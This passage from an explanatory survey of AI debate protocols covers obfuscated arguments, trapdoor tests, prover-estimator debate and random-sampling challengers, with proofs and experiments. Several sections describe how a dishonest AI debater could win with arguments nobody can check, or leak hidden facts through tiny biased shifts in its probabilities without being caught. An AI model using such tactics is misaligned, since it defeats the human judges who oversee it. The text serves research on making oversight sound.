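The version with probabilities also leaves the arguer some freedom, because its figures only have to be close to the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) proved in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an arguer can use this freedom to reveal things the debate isn't about, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. They imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The arguer correctly says that it is, but picks evidence hinting that poor maintenance was to blame.

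In the mathematical version, the arguer shifts every probability it reports up by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true and down by Δ if it is false. For K = 1, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points is too small for an honest challenger to dispute successfully. But over T steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until much of the hidden fact is revealed. With the largest such shift, Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million steps. Similarly, it takes several million tosses to detect that a coin lands heads 50.04% of the time.

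Holland and colleagues suggest letting the challenger also dispute the arguer's average error over the last W steps. This catches steady shifts √W times smaller than those a check of one step can catch. An unbiased arguer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an arguer that uses a shift large enough to be caught wins less than 1% of the time. The judge then has to check the whole window instead of one step, which uses some of the human time the protocol was meant to save.

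These theorems cover one particular way of leaking information, and nobody has shown that trained debaters leak it that way. The verdict is also still correct. The result matters for training because rewarding a model for winning doesn't determine which of the many winning arguments it will learn to give.

### Why bounded debaters can't get beyond MA

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same limit in 2020. A reader suggested that each debater write a detailed argument in advance, and that the other quote passages from it that contradict each other or lack support. Barnes and Christiano replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But this method covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. In complexity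 terms, debates between bounded debaters can settle only problems in *MA*, instead of the much larger class PSPACE they had originally hoped for.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, writes down a proof. Arthur, who has only polynomial time and a coin to toss, checks it. A problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking that meets two conditions:

- For every true claim, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability above 2/3.
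- For a false claim, he accepts any proof with a probability below 1/3.

Without coin flips, MA would be NP. Here Arthur can also query the human-judgement oracle, so MA covers the claims whose entire proof someone could feasibly check with enough human help.

Bounded debaters can't solve problems outside MA. Suppose a protocol always lets the honest side win, and both honest debaters run in polynomial time once the arguer has a written solution to start from. Arthur can ask Merlin for that solution and then simulate the whole debate himself, playing the honest arguer, the honest challenger and the judge. If the claim is true and Merlin's solution is good, the arguer wins the simulation. If the claim is false, the challenger wins whatever Merlin wrote, because an honest challenger can beat any arguer. Arthur therefore gets the right answer without a debate, so the problem was already in MA.

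Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove a related result that requires only the honest challenger to be efficient. Their judge runs the challenger's program and exchanges messages only with the arguer. This turns the debate into an equally reliable argument made by a single system.

But the judge now has to do the challenger's work. In a debate, the challenger predicts what people would say without asking them. A judge working alone has to ask them. In the caffeine example, people would have to give an opinion on every study instead of one. The second debater therefore saves a great deal of human effort, but if it is efficient, a sufficiently patient judge could settle the same questions without it. Chiesa and colleagues note that a single system can't offer the same saving in general.

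Their main subject is privacy. For example, an employer might want to check an AI system's claim that someone is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records. They prove that some claims can't be checked this way even if the checker has much more time than the original computation took, and the reduction extends this result to debates. They also show that checking becomes possible if whoever answers the questions adds a cryptographic signature to each answer. The arguer can then prove that it holds a complete signed record, and no challenger is needed. That may suit a database or a laboratory. If the answers are human judgements, though, a person has to give and sign each one, so the method doesn't save the expert any time.

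### Shortcuts that people can't check

An AI system may reach its answers by shortcuts it picked up in training, and the same reasoning written in steps a human can follow may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a possible reply based on the extended Church–Turing thesis, a conjecture that an ordinary computer can imitate any other computation with only a polynomial slowdown. If that is true, and human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, the human version need be only polynomially longer than the AI system's. But it can still be too long to write out. If a shortcut of t steps takes t¹⁰⁰ steps in the human version, a ten-step shortcut takes 10¹⁰⁰.

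Recursion then looks attractive again, because the debaters could use the short version as a guide and unpack only the part in dispute. The post models this with two oracles, H for human judgement and D for the debaters' trained heuristics. Either can answer "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't. Any single answer from D can be broken down into steps that H can check.

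Suppose that a program has t steps, each of which relies on an answer from D, and that each of these answers takes t human-sized steps to explain. The debate has two levels:

1. The arguer writes out the t steps, including D's answers.
2. The challenger disputes one of the answers.
3. The arguer explains that answer in t human-sized steps.
4. The challenger disputes one of those steps.
5. The judge checks it.

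With two levels, the arguer writes 2t steps, while a full explanation would take t². With k levels, the arguer writes about kt steps instead of t^k. For t = 1,000 and k = 4, that's about 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

The outcome depends on the challenger's choice in step 2. If D knows all the answers, the challenger looks for an answer from the arguer that differs from D's and disputes it. But if D returns "I don't know" for every question, as with the ranges of possible factors, the challenger has nothing to compare the arguer's answers with. One wrong answer that neither side can identify is then enough to cancel the whole saving.

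### Testing whether the arguer knows what it claims

Even if the challenger can't find the wrong answer, the arguer has lied by claiming to know all the other answers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores whether the challenger could expose that lie instead. The challenger would make up a similar question whose answer it already knows and ask a copy of the arguer that hasn't seen the debate. The challenger's secret knowledge of the answer is called a *trapdoor*.

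In the factoring example, the arguer has claimed that no range contains a factor of RSA-2048. To test it, the challenger could multiply two random 1,024-bit primes to get a new number, y. A computer can do this quickly. The challenger then asks the copy whether y has a factor in a range that it chose to contain one of the primes. The copy can't factor y either. If it says "no factor", as the arguer did throughout the debate, the challenger can move the debate to this question and win by dividing y by that prime.

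If the copy says "I don't know", the challenger has to go back and dispute one of the arguer's original answers.

The test works only if the challenger can make up such questions and the arguer can't tell them from real ones. If the challenger used primes of 900 bits, y would be noticeably shorter than RSA-2048, so the copy could recognise the test and truthfully say that it doesn't know, while the arguer went on lying about RSA-2048. Outside mathematics, it may be hard to make test questions that the copy can't recognise. A challenger that suspects a currency converter has a bug could plant one in a working converter and ask the copy whether that converter works, but the planted bug would have to look like a mistake that programmers really make.

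### Questions that the challenger can't make up

Sometimes the challenger can't produce a suitable question. The post's counterexample uses a hash, like the fingerprints in outsourced computing, and relies on it being infeasible to work backwards from a hash to an input. Suppose the input has two parts, x and w. Given x, the puzzle is to find a w that makes the hash all zeros.

To test the arguer, the challenger needs an x and a w that solves it. It can't work backwards from the all-zero output, and finding even one such pair is infeasible, so the challenger can't set a test to which it knows the answer.

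A small change to the puzzle makes the test possible: the puzzle now gives both x and a target output, and asks for a w that produces that target. The challenger picks x and w at random, computes the output, and announces it as the target. It knows a solution because it chose w before the target, and nobody can feasibly tell this puzzle from one with a random target. Similarly, someone can write a timetable first and then make up constraints to fit it, which can produce a puzzle that is very hard for anyone else to solve.

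The all-zeros puzzle shows that trapdoor questions don't always exist, but it isn't a complete obfuscated argument. The post asks readers for a natural problem that splits into parts nobody can make test questions for.

Assuming that every question comes up about as often as its opposite might guarantee trapdoor questions, but an honest arguer could then fail the test. The challenger could take any question and any proposed solution. If the solution works, the challenger asks that question. If not, the challenger asks the opposite question, which the proposal does solve. An honest arguer could fail because an easy question can have a very hard opposite. For example, a computer can quickly find out whether there is a route of at most 10 km between two places on a map, but nobody knows a fast way to find out, on large maps, whether there is a route longer than 10 km that never visits the same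 place twice. An arguer that honestly knows all about short routes would fail a test on long ones.

### "I don't know"

A reader raised the simpler objection that the copy could say it doesn't know. The arguer might claim special knowledge of the original number, perhaps because it chose the factors. A copy that admits it can't factor the challenger's number y hasn't contradicted that claim. The rules also can't treat every "I don't know" as a confession, because an arguer that really did choose the factors would have to give the same answer about y.

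The researchers behind the post replied that the test would need a further argument showing that the two problems are about equally difficult. Then, if the arguer kept saying "I don't know" to similar problems, that would be evidence that it couldn't reliably know the answer to the original one. But they had found no useful way to state that assumption formally, so they didn't know how to make the protocol work. They added that they already had a different protocol with better properties. Prover-estimator debate followed in 2025, in which the challenger assigns probabilities to the arguer's claims instead of having to say which one is false.

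## Can the honest debater win by stating its uncertainty instead of choosing a half?

In the recursive protocols so far, a challenger that knows a claim is false has had to say which part is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give this job to the arguer in prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025. The arguer (the prover) still splits the claim, but the challenger (the estimator) only says how likely each part is to be true. The arguer must then pick a part and say whether the challenger's estimate for it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the error, the arguer has no basis for choosing, and the challenger wins.

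Code reviewers often work in a similar way. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. An honest arguer can supply enough tests to show that the code very likely works, even if the reviewer isn't sure about any one of them. If the code fails in a way that neither debater can identify, the challenger can assign low probabilities to the arguer's claims, and the arguer can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

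### One round and its reward

The arguer first answers the question, and the challenger says how likely each answer is. The arguer gets a small starting reward, in proportion to the probability that the challenger gave to the arguer's answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The arguer says whether the challenger's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The arguer splits the claim into q parts.
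3. The challenger gives a probability for each part. Its answer for one part may depend on whether the earlier parts are true, as under the conditioning rule of 2020.
4. A computer combines these probabilities by an agreed rule, such as AND, to find out how likely they make the current claim.
5. If the result differs from the challenger's earlier estimate in the direction that the arguer named, the arguer gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the arguer loses the difference. An arguer that said "about right" gains and loses nothing.
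6. The arguer picks the part to debate next.

The actual rules use random draws in steps 4 and 5, but these are the arguer's average rewards. The challenger loses whatever the arguer gains.

Now suppose that the change to the accounting program works. The challenger has given this a probability of only 30%, and the arguer says that 30% is too low. The arguer splits the claim into one about the currency converter and one about the code around it. If the challenger now gives 90% for the converter, and 80% for the other code if the converter is right, its estimates imply a 72% probability that the change works. The arguer gains the difference, 0.42.

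The challenger can avoid this loss by giving two probabilities that multiply to 30%, such as 60% and 50%. But an arguer that knows the converter is right can then pick the converter and say that 60% is too low.

A challenger could keep lying as long as its estimates were consistent with each other, so the last round compares its estimate with the judge's answer. Suppose the debate has narrowed to the claim that the converter turns 100 euros into 108 dollars at a rate of 1.08. The challenger gives this claim a probability of 60%, and the arguer says 60% is too low. The judge multiplies and finds the claim true, so the arguer gains 0.4. If the claim had been false, the arguer would have lost 0.6.

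The judge may need details of the arguer's case to decide the last claim. These details come from a copy of the arguer that hasn't seen the debate, so the arguer can't change its case to suit how the debate has gone. Cross-examination served the same purpose in OpenAI's trials.

### An error that neither debater can find

Suppose the arguer claims that 64 additions are all correct. The challenger knows from a bank statement that exactly one is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The arguer splits the claim into eight batches of eight additions.

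The challenger gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each batch a 1/8 chance of containing the error. Under the 2020 rules, this kind of answer didn't help, because it didn't show where the error was. Now the arguer, rather than the challenger, needs that information. The arguer picks a batch and says that 7/8, the challenger's estimate of the probability that the batch is sound, is too low. This is probably right, since seven of the eight batches are sound, but the estimate for a sound batch is off by only 1/8.

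The arguer then splits the batch into single additions. The challenger spreads its doubt over them, giving each a 63/64 chance of being correct. The arguer picks one addition and again says the estimate is too low, and the judge checks that addition. The arguer gains 1/64 if the addition is correct, which happens 63 times out of 64, and loses 63/64 if it is wrong, so on average it gains nothing.

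If each split has q parts, the challenger's estimate for a sound part is off by 1/q after the first split and 1/q² after the second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case to show why an arguer gains so little by obfuscating.

If the challenger had picked parts at random, the arguer would have earned only 1/64 more by telling the truth than by lying, which is the reward gap of 1/q^d. Here the lie earns nothing, and the arguer doesn't get the starting reward either, because the challenger gave the arguer's answer a probability of 0.

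An arguer that knew where the error was could always pick a sound addition and be certain of gaining 1/64. To prevent this, the challenger has to know what the arguer knows. It can then assign all its doubt to the addition that is wrong, so the arguer gains nothing by picking any of the others.

### Arguments that a single error can overturn

Suppose that all 64 additions are correct, but a dishonest challenger gives the same estimates as before. The honest arguer can pick any addition, say that the estimate is too low, and gain 1/64, which is hardly more than a dishonest arguer gets. The challenger has denied a true claim with complete confidence, but its estimate for each addition was off by less than 2%.

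A challenger couldn't spread its doubt thinly across an argument that survives a few errors. Suppose the arguer claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A challenger that is certain the claim is false must therefore expect at least ten of the 40 to be wrong, so on average it must doubt each one by at least 25%. The arguer can pick a study that the challenger doubts at least that much and show that it is sound.

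*Stability*, written ρ, measures this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the challenger estimates that each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, it estimates that the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

If each of the 40 studies that support the drug, out of 60, is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 40ε. At least ten must be wrong to overturn the majority, so the probability of overturning it is at most 40ε/10, or 4ε. This gives ρ = 4, the value Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single error would overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50. For a conjunctive argument with q parts, ρ = q.

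Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to ask for stability when an argument rests on human judgement. Researchers who combine many studies do something similar when they drop each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes.

Completeness needs stability because an honest arguer has to earn a noticeable reward even when the challenger lies. Soundness doesn't need it, because an arguer whose argument is too easily overturned may get almost no reward for a true answer but still can't profit from a false one. In the example with one wrong addition out of 64, a single error is enough to overturn that kind of argument, and the challenger still stopped the dishonest arguer from gaining anything.

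### Why later rounds count for more

Even with a stable argument, a lying challenger can shrink its error with each split. If ρ = 4, it can completely deny a true claim by being 25% wrong about the parts, then defend that by being about 6% wrong about the subparts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore multiply the rewards by ρ in each round.

Suppose a true claim rests on two levels of two-thirds majorities, so that there are two splits before the judge decides. The starting reward has a weight of 1/64, the first split 1/16, the second 1/4, and the judge's answer 1. If the challenger is honest, the arguer gets the starting reward of 1/64 and nothing after that. If the challenger gives the true claim a probability of 0, the arguer loses the starting reward but earns more later:

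| When the challenger stops lying | Its smallest possible error just before | Weight of that round | What the arguer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| At the second split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Never, so the judge decides | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

By lying, the challenger saves 1/64 of a point but loses at least 1/16, whenever the debate ends. If every round had the same weight, the challenger could deny the arguer a full point at the start and lose only 1/16 at the end, so it would gain by lying.

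However, the weights also shrink the honest arguer's reward as the debate gets deeper. With d splits, the starting reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For four levels of splits into 60 parts with ρ = 4, this is 1/1,024. That is small, but the tree has almost 13 million leaves, and random choices would give a reward gap of only one in 13 million.

### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 6.1, sets a minimum for the arguer's total reward, V, when it is honest and a maximum when it lies.

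- **Completeness.** Suppose that for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions, the arguer knows the right answer to every claim in its tree, and that for at least a share 1 − γ, its splits are ρ-stable. Then there is an honest strategy for the arguer with which, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions, E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds against any challenger, however powerful.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy the arguer might use, there is a challenger that limits its average reward over all questions to E[V] ≤ P(the arguer's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

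Here E is the average, P is the probability, and η is an error that the challenger can reduce by doing more work. An arguer that is always right scores about 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. One that is right 90% of the time scores at most 0.9/ρ^(d+1) + η. So honesty scores higher if η is small compared with 0.1/ρ^(d+1).

The challenger in the proof has a size on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where n is the length of the question, and the challenger can consult the arguer's own strategy at every step. This cost grows exponentially with q because the challenger has to give a probability to every combination of true and false parts, and q parts have 2^q combinations. With 60 parts, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 10⁵⁴. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to stay constant as the questions get longer.

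Splitting into three parts reduces this factor to 512. If three sources all support a claim and any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5. But η must also be smaller than the honest arguer's reward, so the factor 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ^(2(d+1)). With three parts and ten levels, ρ^(2(d+1)) is about 7,500, which multiplies the 512 and the other factors. The tree has only 59,049 leaves, so checking every leaf would probably take less work. The advantage over reading the whole argument is guaranteed only for very large arguments with suitable values of q and ρ.

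### Estimates that the arguer can't beat

The challenger can win without knowing which parts are true. It needs probabilities that the arguer can't distinguish from the truth, a property computer scientists call *indistinguishability*. Similarly, a bookmaker can make money without knowing which horse will win, as long as its customers can't find a horse whose odds are wrong.

The proof fixes the arguer's strategy and builds a challenger to match it:

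1. Start with a challenger that treats every combination of answers to the parts as equally likely.
2. Look for a test that the arguer could carry out and that separates the challenger's probabilities from the true answers. For example, on average over the questions, the parts that the arguer picks might be true more often than the challenger says. The test must show a difference of at least δ.
3. Adjust the challenger's probabilities to reduce that difference.
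4. Repeat until no such test is left.

This process is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for improving estimates by small corrections. Known error bounds for the method imply that the process must stop after O(2^(2q)/δ²) steps. The finished challenger only needs to apply the corrections in order, and it can compute each one by running the arguer's strategy.

At that point, the arguer can earn only a small reward, at most 2δ per round on average. Its reward in any round depends on which part it picked and which direction it named, so an arguer that earned a lot could be used as a test to tell the estimates from the truth. The same reasoning applies to the starting reward. On average, the challenger agrees with the arguer's answers about as often as the truth does, which is why the soundness bound includes the share of right answers.

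In step 2, someone has to compare the estimates with the true answers, which could take exponential computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore point out that nobody can run this procedure in practice. The proof shows that a suitable challenger of limited size exists, but a developer would have to hope that training finds it.

The challenger also has to match a particular arguer, so the solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the challenger several times for every update to the arguer, so that the arguer always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. They add that a developer could tell from the arguer's average reward whether training had worked, because the reward falls below a known level if the arguer can't give stable arguments that it knows to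 be right. But this check can fail if the challenger is poorly trained, because a dishonest arguer may then get a high reward.

### The corrected definition of stability

This version of the theorem dates from July 2026. In the first preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using the challenger's conditional probabilities, but the main theorem didn't hold under that definition. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall probability of each part, regardless of the others.

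In the example of the eight additions, the challenger's conditional answers were 7/8, 6/7 and so on, down to 1/2 and 0. If all eight additions are correct, the last answer is completely wrong, because it says that addition 8 must be wrong if the first seven are right. Yet the challenger's overall doubt about addition 8 is only 1/8, the same as for the others. A dishonest challenger would use estimates like these, so the corrected definition includes them, whereas a definition that covers only small errors in the conditional answers leaves them out.

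The range of ρ has also changed. In 2025, ρ had to be below 1, so the error in a conclusion had to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. Barnes noted at the time that this ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right. The corrected definition allows ρ to be above 1, with a smaller reward for the arguer. A conjunctive argument is now allowed, but with ρ = q its honest reward is 1/q^(d+1), which is no better than the gap from random choices.

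### What the guarantee leaves out

Honest arguments can therefore still fail. An honest debater with a correct proof of 1,000 steps may know that every step is right, but a dishonest challenger can cast a little doubt on each one. The honest debater would then have to find another argument for the same conclusion, and there may not be one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one way to make an argument more stable, based on John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The arguer replaces each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, so that a few mistakes don't change the result. But if twenty studies all rely on one faulty dataset, they may all be wrong, and the arguer could earn a reward for defending the wrong majority answer. The protocol can't detect this, so someone has to know how the evidence was produced, or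 the debaters have to argue about that too. Although soundness doesn't need stability, this way of achieving stability makes safety depend on the evidence being independent.

The honest debater must also know the answers to all its subclaims. Irving said that without this condition, one could restate a problem in an algebraic form that always provides plenty of independent evidence. The argument would then count as stable, even though the debater couldn't work out what the evidence was.

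The soundness guarantee is an average over questions. The challenger's probabilities can be badly wrong about a particular question if the arguer can't tell which question that is, so a dishonest arguer may win a single debate. A developer could use the rewards for training, but not as verdicts on individual questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol with a guarantee for each question separately. They based it on fractional block sensitivity, a measure that is equivalent to stability.

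Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, asked what would happen if people made the same kind of mistake every time, such as rating any claim with negative wording as improbable. The arguer writes the parts and chooses between them, so it could steer the debate towards such a claim. The challenger could try to predict the judge's answers, but if those answers contradict each other, it will lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that this was a big issue. He thought better protocols might protect against some kinds of systematic error, but others would make the result unsafe even if somebody examined every branch of the argument.

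### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had put the problem into a form that allowed proofs. But she wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the paper's title, "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading and believed it was going to change, but the corrected version has kept it.

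Jacob Pfau asked her why. He suggested that she might already have thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, in which case the result should still be new to most other people. Or she might have doubted that the mere existence of a small enough challenger had any practical value.

Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. A judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano described in 2020 was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their examples.

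The 64 additions support her view. The challenger gives the same estimates whether one addition is wrong or none is, and the arguer earns very little in either case. This is close to the rule under which the judge trusts a challenger that says there's a flaw somewhere. Prover-estimator debate improves on that rule for stable arguments, because a challenger that objects to a stable argument has to be substantially wrong about some part of it. But it offers little for long arguments that need every step to be right, which were the original problem.

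Barnes would prefer a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust a long and delicate proof about primality testing, but not a long list of ranges that supposedly contain no factors.

Irving hoped for more trials with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted judges who were well informed and had time to engage with the debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether the judges reached the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant amount.

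How often stable arguments exist in practice is still an open question. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

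### An attempt to train models this way

Guan and Hou, two Harvard researchers, presented an experiment with prover-estimator debate at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2026. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The arguer split the claim into parts, the challenger gave probabilities for them, and the arguer picked one part to continue with. The debaters repeated these steps until they reached a claim simple enough to check.

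Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with verdicts decided by majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou ran up to 100 rounds of training with this Llama model, updating the challenger every round and the arguer every fifth round, following the advice to let the challenger adapt first.

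The challenger was trained to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the right answers (1 for true, 0 for false). Reinforcement learning rewarded the arguer for exposing bad estimates and for splits that led to correct answers.

Neither debater clearly improved. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a steady trend. The arguer's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

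A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The arguer's first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next one was barely related to the first. The challenger gave estimates near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game may reward honesty once both players respond well to each other, but training adjusts a model in small steps that may never reach that point. In their runs, each weakness made the others worse. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers noisy, which made it harder for the challenger to learn good probabilities, and the arguer then had no clear errors to exploit.

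The paper argues that the problem comes from how the training is structured rather than from its scale. But its experiment can't separate the two, because small models that can't yet split a claim sensibly would fail under almost any rules. The one-billion-parameter arguer was also updated only once every five rounds, for a total of at most 20 updates. The published results compare the trained debaters only with untrained ones, so it's unclear whether ordinary recursive debate would have done any better.

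The challenger's task was easier in one respect than it would be in a real application, because the larger models labelled the subclaims as true or false and the challenger learned directly from those labels. In the protocol, the judge decides only the last claim, and the challenger learns about the others mainly from its own inconsistencies. Even with the labels, the challenger did not improve, which suggests that giving good probabilities for free-form claims about a long text is hard for models of this size.

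The experiment also didn't test what the protocol was designed for, because the debates were shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the theory. They recommend first making sure that the judge's answers are reliable and that the splits make sense, then training the challenger on its own until its probabilities are accurate. They would try deep trees with hidden errors only after joint training had become stable.

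## For which arguments does choosing at random work?

Guan and Hou's challengers never learned to give accurate probabilities. Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that doesn't require the challenger to estimate anything. The challenger works out how much the arguer's conclusion depends on each part of the argument, then either rejects the argument as too fragile or picks a part at random.

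Choosing at random rarely finds a single flaw among a million leaves, but it works well when an argument for a false conclusion must contain many false parts. In Li and colleagues' example, an AI agent justifies a modelling assumption by claiming that two thirds of published papers support it. If there are 60 papers and no more than half support the assumption, the agent must have misreported at least ten of the 40 it counts in favour. A challenger that picks one of those 40 at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper.

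If the agent had said that 31 of the 60 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper would make the conclusion false, and a random pick might find that paper only one time in 31. Under the new rules, the challenger can win just by showing that the argument is this fragile.

### The rules

The two sides agree in advance on a limit, ρ, and on a rule for combining the answers to the parts, such as AND or a majority vote. Each round then has three steps:

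1. The arguer splits the current claim into q parts and says whether each is true or false. If these answers don't yield its answer to the whole claim under the agreed rule, it loses at once.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the arguer's answers. If the result is above ρ, the arguer loses at once.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part.

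After d rounds, the judge answers the question at the leaf, and the arguer wins if it gave the same answer.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The calculation in step 2 uses a measure from query complexity, the study of how many pieces of its input an algorithm must read. A set of parts is a *sensitive block* if reversing the arguer's answers to exactly those parts would change the conclusion. If the arguer claims that every part of a conjunctive argument is true, each part is a sensitive block by itself. If it claims that 40 of 60 papers support an assumption, any ten of those 40 form a sensitive block.

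An argument is more fragile if it contains many separate sensitive blocks, because a decisive error could be in any of them. A conjunction of q parts has q separate blocks, while the 40 papers can be split into only four blocks of ten. If 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, 17 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Three separate blocks of 17 fit into 66, with 15 papers left over. *Fractional block sensitivity* accounts for the leftover papers by letting blocks overlap, with each counted as only a fraction of a block. This gives 66/17, or about 3.9.

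To define it exactly, give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0. The weights of all the blocks that contain any one part may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every part i.

This is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the variables. Every linear program has a partner called its *dual*. The dual here gives a weight t_i of at least 0 to each part instead of each block:

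minimise Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

In the terms of *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016), the first program packs as much weight as possible into the blocks, and the second uses as little weight as possible to hit every block. The total in the first can never exceed the total in the second:

Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B · (Σ_{i in B} t_i) = Σ_i t_i · (Σ_{B containing i} w_B) ≤ Σ_i t_i.

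The first step holds because the part weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and the last because the block weights on any part add up to at most 1. The smallest possible total of the part weights equals the largest possible total of the block weights, by a general theorem about linear programs. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces this equality to work by Tal in 2013.

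The dual solution tells the challenger how to choose. It picks part i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j.

For a conjunction of q parts, each part is a sensitive block, so each t_i must be at least 1. Setting them all to 1 gives a total of q, so the fractional block sensitivity is q. The challenger picks each part with probability 1/q.

For the 40 papers out of 60, giving each of the 40 a weight of 1/10 makes every block of ten add up to 1. The overall total is 4, and it can't be lower because there are four separate blocks. The challenger picks each of the 40 with probability 1/40 and ignores the other 20, since finding more support among them wouldn't overturn the majority.

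Sometimes the best probabilities are unequal. Suppose a regulator should approve a drug if it is safe and at least two of three trials found that it works. The arguer says the drug is safe and all three trials found that it works. The safety claim is a sensitive block, and so is any pair of trials. The best weights are 1 for safety and 1/2 for each trial. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.5, gives the probabilities, so the challenger picks the safety claim 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. Whether the arguer is wrong about safety or about two trials, the challenger has a 40% chance of picking a false part. If it picked all four parts with equal probability, it would find a false safety claim only 25% of the time.

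The measure depends on both the rule and the arguer's answers. If the arguer says that eight additions are not all correct because addition 6 is wrong, the only sensitive block is addition 6. The measure is then 1, and the challenger always picks that addition.

This measure is the same as the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable at a split exactly when its fractional block sensitivity there is at most ρ.

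### Why the challenger catches a false claim

Suppose the arguer has answered the current claim wrongly and its split passes both checks. Let E be the set of parts it has also answered wrongly. If we corrected those answers, the agreed rule would give the right answer to the whole claim, which is the opposite of the arguer's. So E is a sensitive block, and the weights t_i of its parts add up to at least 1. The weights of all the parts add up to at most ρ, so the challenger picks a part in E with probability at least 1/ρ.

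The arguer has answered that part wrongly too, so the same reasoning applies in the next round. After d rounds, with probability at least ρ^−d, the debate has reached a leaf that the arguer answered wrongly, and the judge's answer exposes the error. If a split fails either check, the arguer loses immediately, which can only increase the challenger's chances.

The challenger needs to know how the parts support the conclusion, but not which parts are false. It can therefore make the right choices in an argument about pipes and pressures without knowing any physics, as long as both sides have agreed on the rule for combining the parts.

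A single debate still lets most false claims through. A dishonest arguer wins all R independent debates with probability at most (1 − ρ^−d)^R, which is below exp(−R/ρ^d), so about 3ρ^d debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching the arguer at least once. Li and colleagues use on the order of ρ^d log n debates for a question of length n, so the chance of missing a false claim falls as questions get longer.

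Suppose a claim rests on 99 papers, 66 of which support it, each paper's conclusion rests on 99 pieces of evidence in the same proportion, and so on for three levels. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the limit ρ is 4, the challenger has at least a 1/4³ = 1/64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. With 191 debates, the chance of catching it is at least 95%, and the judge answers one question per debate.

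| Agreed rule and the arguer's answers | Parts per split | ρ | Levels | Leaves | Debates needed to catch a lie, on average (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves must be true | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Two of three sources are enough, and all three agree | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 59,049 | 58 |
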